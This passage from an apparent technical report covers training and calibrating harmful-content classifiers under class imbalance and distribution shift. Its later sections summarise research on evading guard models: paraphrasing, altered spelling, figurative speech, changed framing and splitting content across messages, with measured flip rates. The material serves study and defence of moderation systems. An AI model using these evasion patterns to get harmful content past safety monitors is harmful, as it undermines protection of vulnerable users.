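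One drawback is that w no longer equals a cost ratio. In the linear setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, the right weight was about the cube of the class imbalance, so a 10:1 imbalance needed a weight of around 1,000. A team that wanted misses to count 19 times as much couldn't just set w to 19. It would have to test several weights on labelled data.

Other researchers keep cross-entropy and change the log-odds inside it. The vector-scaling loss, from Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combines several such changes. For two classes it is

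loss = ω × ln(1 + e^(ι − Δm))

where each class has its own ω, ι and Δ. Setting ι = 0 and Δ = 1 gives ordinary weighted cross-entropy, with ω as the weight. The term ι is an additive logit adjustment, which shifts a class's log-odds by a constant. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, ω and ι stop mattering in the long run and only the multiplier Δ still moves the boundary. Giving harmful texts half the multiplier of harmless ones leaves them with twice the margin.

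At the start of training, a smaller multiplier Δ also makes the model learn less from each harmful example, which moves the decision boundary in the wrong direction. The additive term counteracts this and speeds up learning, so Kini and colleagues use both. They tested the combination on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each class.

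| Training method | Gradual imbalance | Half the classes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Resampling | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Additive adjustment | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplicative adjustment | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 80.8% | 79.1% |

Weighting achieved little here, as the theory predicts. The additive adjustment did far better than the theory suggests, presumably because real training stops well short of the long run. The figures for the last three methods are somewhat optimistic, since Kini and colleagues tuned them on the same images they used to measure accuracy. Tuning also matters a great deal. The vector-scaling loss reached only 58.6% accuracy when Wang and colleagues tried it on their cats and dogs with the published range of settings. A wider search improved that by 10% and put it slightly ahead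 of their own loss.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, point out that the multiclass version of multiplicative adjustment has no lasting effect on a classifier with only two classes, such as harmful and harmless. Applying it to two outputs would produce the ordinary maximum-margin boundary. The two-class formula above does work, because it is a different method, which they call margin adjustment.

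### When a lower threshold is enough

Engineers can also make the additive adjustment after training with ordinary cross-entropy, by shifting each class's log-odds by a constant. With two classes, this is equivalent to changing the threshold. Mor and Carmon compared post-training adjustment with the alternatives in a mathematical model where each class forms a cloud of points in a very high-dimensional space.

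Their model shows how ordinary training fails on a rare class. The boundary depends on sums over the training examples, and random variation among the many harmless examples outweighs what the classifier has learned from the few harmful ones. Suppose there are 100 examples of each class and the classifier misses 1.7% of harmful texts. According to their formula for classifiers without an intercept (the b in the toy model), increasing the harmless examples to 9,900 while keeping the same harmful ones raises the miss rate to 38%. With an intercept, the classifier misses nearly all harmful texts.

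Discarding 9,800 of the harmless examples would bring the miss rate back to 1.7%. Well-tuned margin adjustment does better by keeping them, with an error rate of about 0.14% on each class if the classes are equally distinctive. Under the same condition, Mor and Carmon prove that shifting the log-odds after training does at least as well as margin adjustment. Margin adjustment may do better if the rare class is more distinctive, and no method was best in every case.

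This is encouraging for teams that would rather not retrain a model whenever the cost ratio changes, though the mathematical model is much simpler than real text. Its predictions matched the results fairly well for a simple classifier using image features from CLIP, a pretrained model, but only partly when Mor and Carmon retrained CLIP itself. The image comparisons also measure accuracy at a fixed decision rule. A moderation team can choose its threshold, so it needs to know whether a new loss ranks harmful texts higher, which accuracy doesn't measure.

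### Weighting clear-cut examples

Weights can also vary by example. Kang and Mussmann tried weighting examples by the costs used to compute normalized excess cost. On Jigsaw, an error counts for more when annotators agree about the comment. The table shows the normalized excess cost (lower is better) for some of the methods on their four real data sets.

| Training method | Jigsaw comments | High blood pressure | Injured turkeys (photos) | Wild plants (photos) |
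|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.76% | 14.83% | 4.16% | 10.39% |
| Cost-weighted | 1.79% | 14.46% | 3.55% | 11.08% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 5.13% | 26.92% | 7.09% | 17.99% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 97.34% | 82.11% | 95.25% | 90.26% |

Kang and Mussmann found that cost weighting made no real difference on the Jigsaw data, helped on the turkey data and hurt on the plant data. They also tried resampling by cost, predicting the cost directly and several other methods, but none helped consistently.

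Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example the model already gets right with 90% confidence counts for a hundredth as much as it would under cross-entropy. This concentrates training on hard examples, whereas this measure rewards getting the clear-cut ones right. Kang and Mussmann blame that mismatch for the poor results. It may not fully explain the result for γ = 2, where the Jigsaw model must have labelled nearly every comment toxic to reach 97%. Nothing in the formula favours the toxic label, so the way they trained the model may also have contributed. Mor and Carmon add that focal loss wouldn't solve the fading problem, since in the long run it leads to the same boundary as cross-entropy.

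A fixed penalty on misses could still raise recall despite these results. Kang and Mussmann's costs apply to harmful and harmless comments alike, so they don't push the classifier towards flagging more, and flagging more wouldn't in itself improve its score on their measure. The fading of weights can't explain the Jigsaw result in the table, which came from a simple model of word frequencies with L2 regularisation. That model is very unlikely to have fitted all 1.8 million comments perfectly.

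The results are more relevant to severity weights, which also vary between examples. Kang and Mussmann suggest that cost weighting helps to the extent that a model can predict the cost from the input. On artificial data where the features almost completely determined the cost, weighting reduced the normalized excess cost by 20%. On the plant photographs, weighting hurt when they kept the underlying image model fixed and helped when they retrained it, perhaps because retraining let the model learn features that predict the cost. If this is right, a severity weight will help little when severe and mild cases are worded similarly.

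### Changing the training data

Resampling changes the examples instead of the loss. Repeating each harmful example 19 times is equivalent to a weight of 19, so its effect should fade in the same way. Keeping only one in 19 of the harmless examples also adds ln 19 to the log-odds in the ideal case, but it behaves differently in a large network because it removes points that would have constrained the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class clearly changed what their networks predicted, while weighting did not. Wang and colleagues also found that removing examples was a strong baseline for their own method.

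Randomly discarding harmless training examples would remove most of the survivors' accounts and peer-support posts that resemble harmful text, and a classifier that has seen few of these may well flag more of them. A team could reduce this risk by keeping all the difficult harmless examples and discarding only easy ones, but it would then need to recalibrate the classifier's scores on ordinary traffic.

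Adding new harmful examples can balance the data without discarding any. In *AugmenToxic*, a study from Concordia and McGill universities, Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025) started with 16,225 toxic and 143,346 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw data set. They trained a language model to paraphrase the toxic comments, rewarding it when Google's Perspective service rated the results as toxic. This produced 122,951 usable new examples, enough to balance the data. They then compared classifiers trained on the balanced set with classifiers trained with a weighted loss on the original comments.

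For BERT, precision rose from 75.8% with weighting to 96.9% with synthetic examples, and recall rose from 89.8% to 97.7%. Almost all of the gain in precision comes from a difference in the test sets. Each classifier was tested on comments drawn from its own data, and about 10% of those comments were toxic for the weighted classifier, compared with half for the one trained on synthetic examples. The false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.1%. For RoBERTa, a similar language model, it rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. At the 0.05% prevalence used earlier, the BERT classifier trained on synthetic examples would have a precision of about 1.5%.

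The gain in recall is also hard to interpret. Most of the toxic comments in the second test set were paraphrases written by the same model that wrote the training examples, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that model's style. Bodaghi and colleagues generated up to nine paraphrases of each comment, and a random split would put some in training and others in the test, so the classifiers may also have recognised comments they had already seen in another form. The published comparison has no unweighted classifier trained on the original comments, so the effect of weighting can't be isolated. A fairer test would score every classifier on the same set of real comments.

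### Separate outputs for severity levels

A team can weight each severity level differently, for example 19 for suicidal ideation and 200 for imminent self-harm, and train a single score. In the ideal case, the message from the earlier example that could only be ideation scores 0.44, and the one that could also be imminent self-harm scores 0.59, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly flags only the second.

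The single weighted score combines the probability of harm with its severity. A score of 0.59 could mean a 7% chance of ideation or a 0.7% chance of imminent self-harm, and a reviewer can't work out which from the score. Separate outputs, such as LionGuard 2's two levels for self-harm, keep the probabilities apart, so the operator can calibrate each one and apply the costs afterwards. The output for the gravest level is likely to be the least reliable because it has the fewest training examples, and weighting those examples heavily doesn't add new ones. Even so, if the operator later raises the cost of missing imminent self-harm from 200 to 500, separate outputs allow a simple recalculation instead of the retraining that a single weighted score would require.

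## Severity weights when the data change

A team decides when to change its costs, but its traffic can change at any time. A classifier trained on forum posts may end up screening chatbot conversations, or new users may bring slang that the training data lack. Engineers call any difference between the training data and the data a classifier meets in use a distribution shift. Three kinds matter here:

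- Prevalence changes when harmful texts become rarer or more common but look the same as before. Multiplying the odds by a single number corrects for this.
- The texts change when people write in a different style or about different things, while any given text remains as likely to be harmful as it was. Weights can correct for this if the training data include enough texts of the new kind.
- Meaning changes when the same text becomes more or less likely to be harmful, for example because a group starts using an innocent phrase to refer to abuse. If every training example of the phrase is harmless, no weight can turn one into a harmful example, so the team needs new labels.

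A severity weight doesn't correct any of these changes, because it reflects how bad an error is, not how common a text is. It can also make the second kind of change harder to correct.

### Correcting for prevalence

Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on training data in which 10% of texts are harmful, and a platform then runs it on traffic in which 0.1% are. The correction works on the odds, p/(1 − p):

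new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in traffic) / (odds of harm in training data)

The odds of harm are 1/9 in the training data and 1/999 in the traffic, so the platform has to divide the odds for every message by 111. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 1/111, or a probability of about 0.9%. This is the same as subtracting 4.7 from the log-odds of every message.

Without this correction, a threshold tuned on the training data will be wrong for the new traffic. With a cost ratio of 19, Elkan's rule gives a threshold of 0.05. On the new traffic, a score of 0.05 means a probability of only about 0.05%, so a platform that uses this threshold acts as if a miss were 2,109 times as bad as a false alarm. To keep the ratio at 19, it would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected scores to 0.85.

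Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones at the old threshold. In a million texts like the training data, it would raise 90,000 correct flags and 45,000 false alarms, for a precision of 67%. In a million messages of the new traffic, it would raise 900 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms, for a precision of 1.8%. At a cost ratio of 19, its errors on the new traffic would cost more than twice as much as switching it off.

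A change in prevalence alone affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate. If either of those rates changes, the texts or their meanings have changed too.

Severity levels complicate the correction because the prevalence of each level can change separately. If messages about imminent self-harm become half as common while those about suicidal ideation remain as common as before, each level needs its own multiplier. A team can apply these multipliers to separate outputs for each level, but not to a single severity-weighted score.

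The correction also requires an estimate of prevalence in the new traffic. If prevalence is 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones. Engineers can instead estimate prevalence from the share of messages that the classifier flags, using its known recall and false-positive rate, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by more than the prevalence itself.

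### Guard models on unfamiliar text

The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated to begin with, but guard models' calibration varies greatly between data sets. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on public data sets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, but its error ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. The error of the first version of Llama Guard ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%.

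A classifier can give mostly correct verdicts but poorly calibrated probabilities. On prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can't account for most of the calibration error. WildGuard probably assigned much too little confidence to many correct verdicts.

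Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of recalibrating the models without retraining them. One of these, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant, which they chose on one data set and applied to the rest. It reduced the average error on prompts only slightly, from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard and from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard. It also can't correct for prevalence, since a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever constant is used.

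Contextual calibration adjusts a model's scores according to how it rates an input with no content. It helped most of the models on prompts but raised WildGuard's average error to 24.1%. Batch calibration estimates a model's bias from its average prediction on a batch of unlabelled texts. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%. Every prompt in that set is unsafe, so the average prediction should have been high, and the method probably mistook real harm for bias. Liu and colleagues suspect that shifts in the proportion of harmful texts caused the method's poor results more generally. No method worked well for every model and data set, so a team moving a guard model to new traffic needs labelled examples from that traffic.

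### Importance weights for changed texts

When the mix of texts changes, engineers can retrain the classifier with importance weights. If p(x) is how common a text x is in the training data and q(x) is how common it is in the new traffic, the weight for x is q(x)/p(x). Suppose short chat messages make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the new traffic. Each short message gets a weight of 4, and every other text gets 0.67. The classifier's weighted average loss on the training data then matches, on average, its loss on the new traffic.

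Because almost every message is unique, engineers cannot count how often each exact text occurs. They have to compare numerical representations of the texts instead, and these can omit important details. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting as one of the most common remedies for distribution shift but identifies this loss of information as a particular problem for language.

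There is also a circular problem, which Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, tried to solve. Estimating good weights requires a good representation of the data, which usually comes from a trained classifier, but training that classifier requires the weights. Building the representation from an unweighted classifier helped only slightly, because that classifier was biased towards the training data. Their alternative, dynamic importance weighting, starts with equal weights and trains the network for a few epochs. It then repeats two steps on each small batch of examples:

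1. Hold the network fixed and choose weights that make the training examples resemble a small labelled sample from the new traffic, as the network currently represents them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the network.

The method compared favourably with others on three standard data sets, but like all importance weighting, it can't account for a kind of text that never occurs in the training data, because p(x) is zero and there is no example to weight. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023), Fang and several of the same colleagues prove that in that case the weighted training loss is always lower than the true loss, because it omits the classifier's errors on the missing texts. The weighted loss could therefore fall during training while the classifier remained useless on a new phrasing.

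Their solution divides the labelled sample from the new traffic into texts that resemble the training data and texts that don't. It uses the first group to set the importance weights and adds the second directly to the training set. This beat ordinary importance weighting when the traffic contained kinds of data missing from training, but it works only if someone has already found and labelled examples of them. When people write about self-harm in a new way, the current classifier is most likely to miss the examples that need labelling.

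A new phrasing can still be close to the training data in the model's internal representation. When it is, the classifier may handle it correctly without severity weights.

### Heavy weights and small samples

A team that uses both severity weights and importance weights multiplies them. A severe example with a severity weight of 50 and an importance weight of 5 counts as much as 250 ordinary examples. Heavy weights make training depend on the peculiarities of a few texts, and the effective sample size gives a rough measure of the damage:

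effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a training set has 100 severe examples with a weight of 50 and 10,000 others with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 15,000 and their squares to 260,000, so the 10,100 examples have an effective sample size of about 865 equally weighted examples. Now suppose that 20 of the severe examples are written in a style that is five times as common in the new traffic. Multiplying their weights by 5 reduces the effective sample size to about 245, although the other weights barely change.

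*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models, weighted 24 models by usage. One model held 40% of the weight and the effective number of models was only 5.3, so the researchers repeated the weighted analyses without that model. A moderation team could run a similar check by retraining its classifier without a few of the most heavily weighted examples and measuring how much the scores change.

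The weights that match the new traffic exactly are therefore not always the best ones for training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best compromise for a simple linear model with two groups that differ by a constant. If the rare group makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the new data, the best share to give it through weighting is approximately

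p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η)

where η grows with the noise and the number of features and shrinks with the number of examples. Suppose the rare group makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the new data, the model has 99 features, and the noise variance and the difference between the groups are both 1. With 10,000 examples, the best share is 46%, close to the true one. With 1,000 examples, it is only 29%, which means weighting each rare example 3.7 times as heavily as a common one instead of 9 times.

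For real networks, Holstege and colleagues choose the training weights that give the lowest loss on held-out data, calculated with the full importance weights. On standard image and text data sets, this generally improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group, especially when data were scarce. The same approach could suit severity weights. A team could train with whatever smaller weights gave the best result on held-out examples, where errors such as a missed emergency would still count at full weight.

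### Severe examples and explicit vocabulary

Heavy severity weights could also make a classifier rely more on explicit words, if the severe examples in its training data are mostly explicit. For example, suppose a simple word-counting classifier trains on 100 severe harmful texts, 900 milder harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. One explicit word appears in 80% of the severe texts, 10% of the milder ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

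Without weights, the word appears in 17% of harmful texts. Its presence adds 2.8 to a message's log-odds of harm, and its absence subtracts 0.2. If each severe text has a weight of 50, the word appears in 69% of the harmful texts by weight. Its presence then adds 4.2 and its absence subtracts 1.2, so removing the word from a message lowers the log-odds by 5.4 instead of 3.0.

The weights also raise every message's log-odds by 1.8, because they make harmful texts count for more. At a fixed threshold, the classifier therefore still flags more messages without the word than it did before. If the operator raises the threshold to limit false alarms, the classifier may miss more harmful messages without the word than before. Relying more on the word is reasonable as long as it signals severe harm, but becomes a problem when severe messages start to arrive without it.

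In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) study linear models with far more features than training examples. Some features depend on the correct label, while others are spurious and only tend to accompany it. In moderation, an explicit word could be a spurious feature, since it often accompanies harm but also appears in survivors' accounts. A few training examples break the pattern, and a good classifier has to get those right too.

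Behnia and colleagues conclude that weighting those exceptions more heavily in cross-entropy can fail badly, for the same reason that the effect of weights fades in large networks. They prove that the vector-scaling loss can succeed even when exceptions are extremely rare, provided the spurious features are no stronger than the real ones. The method requires the team to know which training examples are exceptions. The proof covers artificial data with normally distributed features, not text.

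A severity weight on explicit examples strengthens the pattern instead of the exceptions to it. Experiments that give the exceptions more weight therefore don't test severity weights directly, though they suggest which direction of weighting helps. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that repeating examples that break a spurious pattern gave higher accuracy on the worst-served group than ordinary training did, and that repeating the examples a first model got wrong worked better still.

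Weights have caused problems on real text too. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments with almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one. They split the comments into four groups, by whether each was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity such as a religion or race, and tracked accuracy on the worst group. When they balanced the classes by weighting or repeating toxic comments, this accuracy collapsed during long training and was no better in the end than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smaller group of heavily weighted toxic comments. Stopping training at the right time appeared to prevent it. The best method, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, was to remove non-toxic comments until the ratio was 3:1 and then repeat toxic ones.

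Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later retrained only a network's final layer, using held-out examples with balanced classes (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*). This could restore worst-group accuracy even when poor balancing had damaged it in the original training. The final layer is a simple linear model on top of a fixed representation, so it doesn't suffer the same instability. A team could therefore try its severity weights on the final layer first, which also takes much less compute than retraining the whole network.

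None of these experiments gave heavier weights to severe, explicit examples and then measured how much the model relied on their vocabulary, so the claim that severity weights increase this reliance is an inference for large networks. Some guard models react strongly to single words, whatever the cause. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the single word "unsafe" only 18%.

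### Moving a self-harm classifier between hospitals

*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a self-harm classifier's errors before and after it was moved to new hospitals. Nurses write short triage notes when patients arrive, and the aim is to use them to count self-harm cases that hospital diagnosis codes miss. A language model screens every note and extracts evidence of self-harm from the ones it selects, then a simple classifier makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues trained that classifier at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and used it at two other Australian hospitals without changing the threshold. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from their published figures.

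| Hospital and period | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne, 2012–2017 | 1.37% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 0.22% |
| Royal Melbourne, 2018–2022 | 1.52% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 0.21% |
| Latrobe, 2012–2017 | 1.68% | 83.8% | 81.3% | 0.33% |
| Latrobe, 2018–2022 | 1.63% | 83.6% | 80.1% | 0.34% |
| Sunshine, 2019–2022 | 1.06% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 0.37% |

Recall held up at every hospital, but precision fell by 13 percentage points at Sunshine Hospital. Lower prevalence explains only part of the drop. It would have reduced precision to about 80% if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed at their original levels. Most of the remaining drop comes from the higher false-positive rate, so the notes or their labels must differ as well. Time alone is an unlikely explanation, since results at the other two hospitals barely changed between periods.

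A classifier trained on Sunshine's own notes had a recall of 77.1% and a precision of 80.5%. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.824, compared with 0.816 for the classifier imported from Royal Melbourne. The two ranked notes about equally well, but the imported classifier behaved as if it had a lower threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest resetting the threshold for each hospital. The imported classifier's probabilities were also least accurate at Sunshine, and a recalibration fitted at Royal Melbourne worked less well at Sunshine than at Latrobe. Recalibrating on each hospital's own notes improved the probabilities at all three.

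Some of the apparent false alarms may reflect differences in labelling. At Sunshine, some were overdoses with documented suicidal intent that the annotators had not labelled as self-harm. Others arose because the annotation rules excluded threats without an act and self-harm that was not the reason for the current visit. Changing the threshold or importance weights cannot resolve a disagreement about what counts as self-harm.

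Chen and colleagues also tested a cost-sensitive network, ClinicalBERT trained on the original notes with weighted cross-entropy. Its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.880 at Royal Melbourne to 0.737 at Sunshine, while the three-stage system's fell from 0.887 to 0.816. The weighted network transferred worse, but the weighting may not be the reason. The three-stage system also had access to the extracted evidence, and the study had no unweighted ClinicalBERT trained on the same notes for comparison.

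### How evasion differs from ordinary drift

The nurses who wrote these notes weren't trying to evade a classifier. At a new hospital, the harmless notes change along with the harmful ones, so reviewers see more false alarms and can tell that something is wrong. When people reword texts to evade a classifier, only the harmful texts change. Recall falls but the false-positive rate stays the same, so reviewers can't see the drop.

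Evasion can also look like a fall in prevalence. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages one month, and then evaders reword theirs so that it catches only 450 of 1,000 the next. If the operator assumes that recall is still 90%, the drop in flags suggests that prevalence has halved. Adjusting the scores for this apparent fall would halve each message's estimated odds of being harmful and cause more misses. Ordinary changes in slang within a self-harm community could have the same effect, so fewer flags don't prove evasion either.

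Evaders also move towards text that the classifier scores as harmless. The training data contain many harmless examples of such text and few or no harmful ones. If there are a few, their importance weights become very large and the effective sample size drops sharply. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier may not catch the reworded messages. If one message in 2,000 with a certain wording is harmful and nothing else distinguishes it, Elkan's rule flags that wording only when a miss is at least 1,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

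Finally, evaders reword again after each correction, whereas Sunshine's nurses would keep writing notes the same way if the hospital reset its threshold. Some evaders may have already changed their wording by the time a team has retrained its classifier on last month's evasions.

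## How rewording lets harmful text go undetected, and how this is measured

Rewording can get harmful text past a classifier because the classifier learns to recognise harm from wording. In training, it learns to use whatever features separate harmful examples from harmless ones, and explicit vocabulary is often the easiest to learn. Someone who changes the vocabulary removes the features the classifier relies on, while the intended reader still understands the message. Estimates of how often this succeeds range from almost never to most of the time, and much of the difference comes from how researchers ran their tests.

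### Why a change of words changes the verdict

Suppose a simple classifier adds up a number for each word in a message, starting from log-odds of −7.6, which corresponds to a prevalence of 0.05%. If a message contains two explicit terms that add 4.5 each, the total is 1.4, or an 80% chance of harm, so the classifier flags the message at a threshold of 0.5. If the sender replaces one term with wording that the classifier has learned nothing about, the total falls to −3.1, or 4.3%. If the sender replaces both, the total falls back to −7.6 because no remaining word counts as evidence of harm, even though the message still means the same thing.

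Large language models do better than this because they represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so they can often recognise a synonym that never appeared in a harmful training example. But they can still learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what makes a text harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes several known weaknesses of guard models to one shortcut, treating explicitness as harm. The chatbot that the guard model protects shares this weakness, so the two tend to miss the same requests, even when nobody is trying to evade them.

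This overlap makes a second layer of protection less useful. If a guard model and a chatbot each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same requests.

### Kinds of rewording

People can reword a message in at least five ways, and each makes it resemble some kind of harmless text.

| Kind | What changes | Harmless text that looks similar |
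|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Characters within words | Typing errors, children's spelling |
| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | Ordinary talk about the same subject |
| Indirect or figurative speech | The sender implies the harmful meaning instead of stating it | Song lyrics, jokes, everyday exaggeration |
| Changed framing | The apparent purpose, such as fiction or research | Real fiction and real research |
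| Spreading over several messages | Each message carries only part of the meaning | Almost any conversation |

The entries in the last column limit how an operator can respond. A classifier that treats odd spelling as a sign of harm will flag messages from many children, and one that treats fiction that way will flag novelists' work. Spreading is the hardest kind for a classifier that reads one message at a time, because if no single message is harmful, it can catch the sender only by flagging ordinary messages.

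People in distress who express themselves indirectly also use some of these kinds of wording, so testing a classifier on figurative language gives some evidence of how well it detects their messages as well as those of people trying to evade it.

Altered spelling is the easiest kind of rewording to test, because software can change characters at random. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise abuse material from file names and folder paths alone, using about a million paths from Project VIC International, a nonprofit that develops tools against such material. The best classifier had a recall of 94%, which fell by about 7 percentage points when they altered 15% of the characters and about 10 points when they altered 20%. One of the simpler classifiers had higher recall on the altered paths than on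 the originals, because random changes can raise a score as well as lower it. The tests simulated an evader who could not see the classifier's output.

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) tested classifiers on offensive tweets. Rewordings designed to evade detection had a larger effect, reducing the share of tweets caught by 11 to 46 percentage points. Human reviewers checked whether the rewordings kept the tweets' meaning.

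### How often a paraphrase flips the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how ordinary paraphrasing affects six open guard models. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for testing hate speech detection, and used a small language model to write replies for the guard models to assess. The same model paraphrased each reply, and they discarded any paraphrase that it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard model then gave the original reply and each remaining paraphrase a probability of being safe, with 0.5 as the threshold.

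The main measure is the label-flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard model's verdict. The table gives this rate separately for texts the model first judged unsafe and texts it first judged safe. "Confidently" means a safety probability of at most 0.25 for texts judged unsafe and at least 0.75 for texts judged safe.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | All unsafe | Confidently safe | All safe |
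|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 59.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 79.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 79.7% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 67.4% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 59.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 63.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

For most of the texts that a guard model flagged, it failed to flag at least one paraphrase. Paraphrases of texts judged safe were almost never flagged. The missed paraphrases look alarming because nobody wrote them to evade detection, but there are several reasons to treat the first two columns with caution.

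Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many texts these percentages are based on, but the number is probably small. Before rounding, the figure for the smaller Granite Guardian is 35.71%, which is 5 out of 14, and the one for the smaller ShieldGemma is 53.12%, which is 17 out of 32. The groups could be larger, since multiples of these numbers would give the same percentages. But three of the six figures in the first column are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, as one would expect from very small groups. If the 35.71% does come from 14 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. The groups of safe texts are much larger, since the lowest rate, 0.06%, is possible only with at least 1,500 texts.

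This imbalance may explain part of the asymmetry. If a guard model judges nearly every text in a collection safe, it probably flags some of the others because of an unusual turn of phrase, and it would judge almost any paraphrase of those safe. If this inference is right, the flip rate should be lower for texts that are plainly harmful however one words them.

The label-flip rate also depends on the number of paraphrases per text. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of passing the guard model, a text with ten paraphrases has a 40% chance of at least one flip. The rate therefore measures how the model performs against someone who keeps rewording a text, not the average share of reworded messages it misses.

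Some flips may be correct, because rewording can change a sentence's meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the judging model accepted at its basic setting had nearly the same meaning. That share rose to 92% when Pinneri and Louizos counted only the model's most confident acceptances, but those included fewer than 7% of the true matches. In one published pair, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is narrower and milder, so a higher score is reasonable.

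The "confidently unsafe" column depends on calibration. Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict at the 0.5 threshold, but it cut the smaller ShieldGemma's confidently unsafe flip rate from 53% to zero by changing which texts counted as confident. The "all unsafe" column is the better one to use because temperature scaling doesn't affect it.

When Pinneri and Louizos tested four unusual styles, such as legal jargon, however, the flip rate for confidently safe texts rose from under 1% to between 6% and 49%. A guard model that reacts to style will therefore flag some safe texts as well as miss some harmful ones.

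Other researchers have found almost no effect from paraphrasing. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) studies guard models for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. English paraphrases did not change the guard models' verdicts beyond their own noise. Of six ways of paraphrasing, only terse wording reduced any guard model's recall, lowering one model's by 1.3 percentage points. False-positive rates changed more, with polite, wordy phrasing lowering one model's by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3.0.

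These results may be consistent with Pinneri and Louizos's, because recall measures detection across all paraphrases, while their flip rate counts only the most successful of several. The agent study also compared each flip rate with a placebo floor, the rate at which verdicts flip from noise alone. Tuteliq Detect, for example, was inconsistent on identical text in about 3% of cases, so a 4% flip rate would show almost no effect of rewording.

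### Indirect language in grooming and self-harm

None of these paraphrase tests was limited to text about child exploitation or self-harm. The closest evidence comes from studies of the real messages that classifiers get wrong.

Sentence encoders turn text into numbers that represent its meaning. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained three of them to grade four-message excerpts from grooming chats as moderate, significant or severe. An excerpt's grade depended on how many of twelve grooming strategies, such as asking for secrecy, human annotators had seen in it. Bihani and Rayz trained separate models on chats with real victims, with police officers and with decoys.

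The encoders did well on moderate excerpts, with F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.90, but scored only 0.26 to 0.49 on significant ones and 0.53 to 0.82 on severe ones. In the decoy chats, the classifier misclassified more than 40% of the significant and severe excerpts. Many of these contained no explicit sexual language. Bihani and Rayz attribute the errors to indirect speech and to coded or altered words, which are often missing from the model's vocabulary.

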